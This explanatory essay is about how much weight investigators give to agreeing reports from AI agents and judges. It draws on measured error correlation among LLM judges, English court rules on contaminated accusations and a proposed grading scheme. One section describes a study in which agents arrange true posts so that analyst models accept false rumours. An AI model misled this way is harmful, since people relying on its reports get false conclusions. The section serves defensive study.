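The formula for the effective number comes from comparing the variances of averages. If each judge's errors have variance *v*, the average over *n* independent judges has variance *v*/*n*. When the errors of every pair of judges have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows to (*v*/*n*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have this same variance. It equals *n* when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when the judges always err together. As *n* grows, it approaches 1/*ρ* but never exceeds it.

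Researchers have measured *ρ* for AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each of the 1,000 test items had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two answers to a question. Five small open models, each used with two different prompts, made up ten of the judges. Three others were leading models from different companies.

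| Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number | Limit for any number of such judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 2.6 |
| Ten judges built on five small models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.41 | 1.8 |

In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the models all gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried established methods of weighting the votes, which closed at most 11%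 of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

Some of this correlation could arise because some items are harder than others. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on the main test. But the sample was chosen to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings. Questions like who deleted a table usually have definite answers, and the correlation could be different for them.

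Ignoring shared errors can change a study's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues used their judges' votes to test whether one set of answers was significantly better than another. In up to 28% of comparisons, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation showed a significant difference, while a test that counted each question once did not.

### What the effective number leaves out

The weight that agreement deserves on a single claim in an incident report depends on how often the agents would all be wrong together. The formula that gives an effective number of 1.41 describes how much an average varies over many questions, so it does not justify raising a report's likelihood ratio to the power of 1.41.

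For two reports, the correlation is enough to calculate how much weight their agreement deserves. If each agent makes a false report with probability *p*, both do so with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.1 and *ρ* at 0.56, this is 0.060, six times the 0.010 expected if their errors were independent. If the agents are equally correlated when the claim is true, both report it with probability 0.73. Their combined likelihood ratio is then about 12 instead of 64, and the probability that the deployment agent ran the script rises from 0.20 to 0.75 instead of 0.94. For three or more reports, the average correlation is not enough, because it doesn't determine how often all of them are wrong at once.

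The average correlation can also be low even when a group of judges fails together. Hossain and colleagues kept their ten judges' votes fixed and reversed the official answer for some questions. They chose questions where judges biased by the order of the two answers already favoured the one that would become wrong. With 20% of the answers reversed, the measured correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. Yet strong majorities became less reliable and were right only 79% of the time. The average correlation fell because the biased judges now often erred when the others did not. An investigator should therefore check which agents err together, as well as the average.

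The effective number also depends on what researchers count as an error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same kind of sentence task as Kohli. When the models' answers were scored as right or wrong, the panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes. When they were compared with the spread of people's answers across the options, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels. Based on how varied the panel's errors were, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5. All three results are far below 32, but none can be used as a general rule for how much to discount agents' reports.

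### Why changing provider may not help

Using models from different companies made little difference to shared errors in Hossain and colleagues' main test. Pairs of leading models from different companies had a mean error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. On a second set of questions, the correlation was 0.60 for the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and 0.32 for the three Gemini models. These estimates are uncertain because accurate models make few errors to compare. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.56 in the table is 0.42 to 0.68.

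The cause of the correlation is unclear. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each question barely changed the correlation among the leading models in the main test. The researchers also gave three small models extra training that rewards preferred answers, and their correlation fell slightly. This was a brief experiment with one training method, so it does not rule out training as the cause.

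Models of different ability were less correlated, with a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and small models. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. However, the small models made more mistakes. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of questions in the main test, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On the second set, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

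Li and colleagues found that careful selection can avoid this trade-off. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and swapped out at most two members. This raised their measure of error diversity by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed were among the six most accurate but duplicated each other's errors.

A company could choose its monitors the same way, by testing combinations on practice incidents instead of relying on brand names. During an investigation, giving the second agent a different record will usually be easier than finding a model with different weaknesses.

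### Five analysts and one feed

Agents can reach the same false conclusion from records that contain only true statements. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with 1,090 rumours from six news events on Twitter. A team of AI agents arranged true material into a series of posts that suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. Five analysts, each a separate run of the same model, read the posts and wrote reports without seeing one another's. The researchers stored each report before they revealed the rumour and asked whether the posts supported it.

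One set of posts about the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. All five analysts accepted the rumour that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In posts about the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, three of five analysts took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages.

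Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of the rumours. A majority vote of the five analysts still accepted between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. Hu and colleagues then gave the original posts and all five reports to another model acting as judge, which still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5%. A blind first review would have prevented the judge from seeing the analysts' reasoning and stated confidence before it decided.

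The analysts worked separately, as agents would if an investigator took their first accounts properly, but their reports were not independent because they had all read the same posts and filled the same gap in the same way. If a majority vote accepts 60% of false claims, its approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. This would raise a 20% chance that a claim is true to no more than 29%.

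This was close to a worst case. The posts were chosen and arranged to mislead, the judge was one fairly small model, and many of the analysts were older models. The rumours included unverified claims as well as false ones. Nobody arranges a server's logs to mislead, but the order of a coordinator's summary might mislead by accident, for instance if it mentions the scheduled cleanup script just before the deployment agent's edit to it.

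Hu and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which a monitor checked whether any single post would establish the rumour by itself and warned the analysts if none did. The remedy also let the analysts answer "uncertain". Across four models and two versions of the test, the share of correct decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. Some of the gain may have come from the new answer alone, because "uncertain" counted as correct for every rumour. The monitor found direct support for only 38.8% of the true claims in the main version, so a claim can be true even if no single record proves it. An investigator can use the same check to find the steps that agents inferred, and then look for a record that would confirm or refute each one.

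### How English courts treat agreeing accusations

In England and Wales, when several people accuse one defendant of similar offences, a jury may treat one accusation as support for another, because independent people are unlikely to make similar false accusations against the same person. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, July 2024 edition), a guide for judges, sets out what a judge should tell the jury when contamination is an issue.

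The jurors first consider whether the witnesses invented their accusations together. If this happened or may have happened, the similarities "count for nothing" and the jury should reject each witness's evidence. If the jurors rule this out, they consider whether one witness may have learned what another was saying and been influenced by it, even unconsciously. If so, the similarities still count for nothing, but the jury may believe the witness after taking the influence into account. The jurors may ask how likely it is that separate people would make similar but untrue accusations only if they are sure that neither happened. The Judicial College, which publishes the guide, updated it in March 2026, so the wording may have changed.

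*R v. Adams* (2019) shows what can go wrong without such instructions. Two people accused the same man of sexual offences in the 1980s. They had met in a pub before one of them gave police a full statement. The trial judge told the jury to consider each charge separately but did not explain whether one person's account could support the other's. The prosecution had not asked to use the accounts in this way, so the judge should have told the jury not to. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions because of this omission, but it was not persuaded that the lack of a warning about collusion would have been enough by itself.

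According to the judgment, jurors do not have to find one accusation proved before using it to support another. Likewise, under Bayes' rule, two weak but independent reports can support each other.

In *R v Ben Smith* (2024), a Court of Appeal case, two women who did not know each other accused the same former partner of rape and controlling behaviour. Before the second woman spoke to police, someone who had heard about the first woman's allegations phoned her and asked how the man had treated her. A witness to the call said the caller gave no details of the allegations, but neither side had the caller testify.

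The trial judge told the jurors to be sure that neither woman had influenced the other, consciously or unconsciously, before they relied on the similarities. The Court of Appeal found this instruction sufficient and said that ruling out contamination, deliberate or innocent, was logically the first issue. It still quashed the convictions and ordered a retrial, because other instructions were confused and the judge had not tailored them to the facts. The disputed phone call resembles the coordinator's leading question to the billing agent, except that an investigator can read the exact wording of that question.

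Police questioning can also raise doubts about whether accounts are independent. In *R v Coull* (2012), a Court of Appeal case, the defendant suggested that police had contaminated two women's accounts by approaching them after another woman's statement. The trial judge had told the jury to decide first whether the complaints "really are independent of one another". The appeal failed, partly because the defence had hardly mentioned contamination at trial.

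English law also requires the judge to stop a trial if contamination of important evidence of the defendant's bad character would make a conviction unsafe. Under section 107 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, the judge must either direct the jury to acquit or discharge the jury so that there can be a new trial. Evidence of one alleged offence counts as bad character evidence when the prosecution uses it to support another charge.

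The courts' rule is stricter than the calculation for copying. A jury gives no weight to similarities that may result from influence, whereas agreement from an agent that copies half the time still has a likelihood ratio of 1.64. This makes sense because jurors must be sure of guilt and cannot re-run a witness to measure *c*. An investigator who can re-run the agent may give its agreement partial weight, but one who can't should give it none, as a jury would. The courts discount only the similarities, not the rest of a witness's evidence. The same approach suits the support agent, whose own observation of failed logins is still good evidence.

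Maddison and colleagues also warn judges about double counting. A jury must not use one accusation to help prove a second and then treat the second as fresh evidence for the first. In *Rex v Brennand* (2023), the Court of Appeal doubted that the guide's sample wording at the time warned juries about this effectively. An investigator would make the same mistake by trusting the support agent because it agrees with the database agent, then citing the support agent to confirm the database agent's report.

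### A proposed grading scheme

The grades below are a proposal based on the calculations, the experiments with AI judges and the English courts' approach. They are not established practice, and none of the experiments described here tested them. An investigator would grade each detail separately.

| Grade | When it applies | Weight of the second report |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The agents observed the detail in records that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, and neither had read the other's account | Multiply the likelihood ratios, after allowing for errors the models may share |
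| Limited | The agents separately read the same record | Count the agreement as a check on the reading, with a combined ratio of at most 1/*s* |
| Weak | The agent had read another account but also checked a record for itself | Use the ratio for copying, with *c* estimated from re-runs, and apply the 1/*s* limit if both agents used the same record |
| None | The agent copied the detail, or the investigator can't establish its source | Use a ratio of 1 |
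| Rejected | The agents may have agreed on a false account or altered the records | Disregard their accounts of the detail and rely on records they could not change |

If both agents inferred the detail instead of finding it in a record, the grade should be no higher than "limited", even if they used different records and came from different companies. Without this cap, the analysts in the rumour study would have received too much credit for filling the same gap.

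In the deleted-table example, the support agent's and the billing agent's claims about the script carry no weight as corroboration. Agreement on the time of the deletion is graded "strong", because the database agent found the time in the activity log and the support agent separately saw logins fail from 02:14. If another agent read the activity log without having seen any other account, its agreement about the script would be "limited". A matching entry in the deployment server's command log would make the agreement "strong", provided the log could distinguish the deployment agent from an engineer using its account.

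The investigator should publish the reason for each grade and list any agents that read the same records but did not report the detail. Anyone who later learns that two agents shared a source can then correct the grade without repeating the whole investigation.
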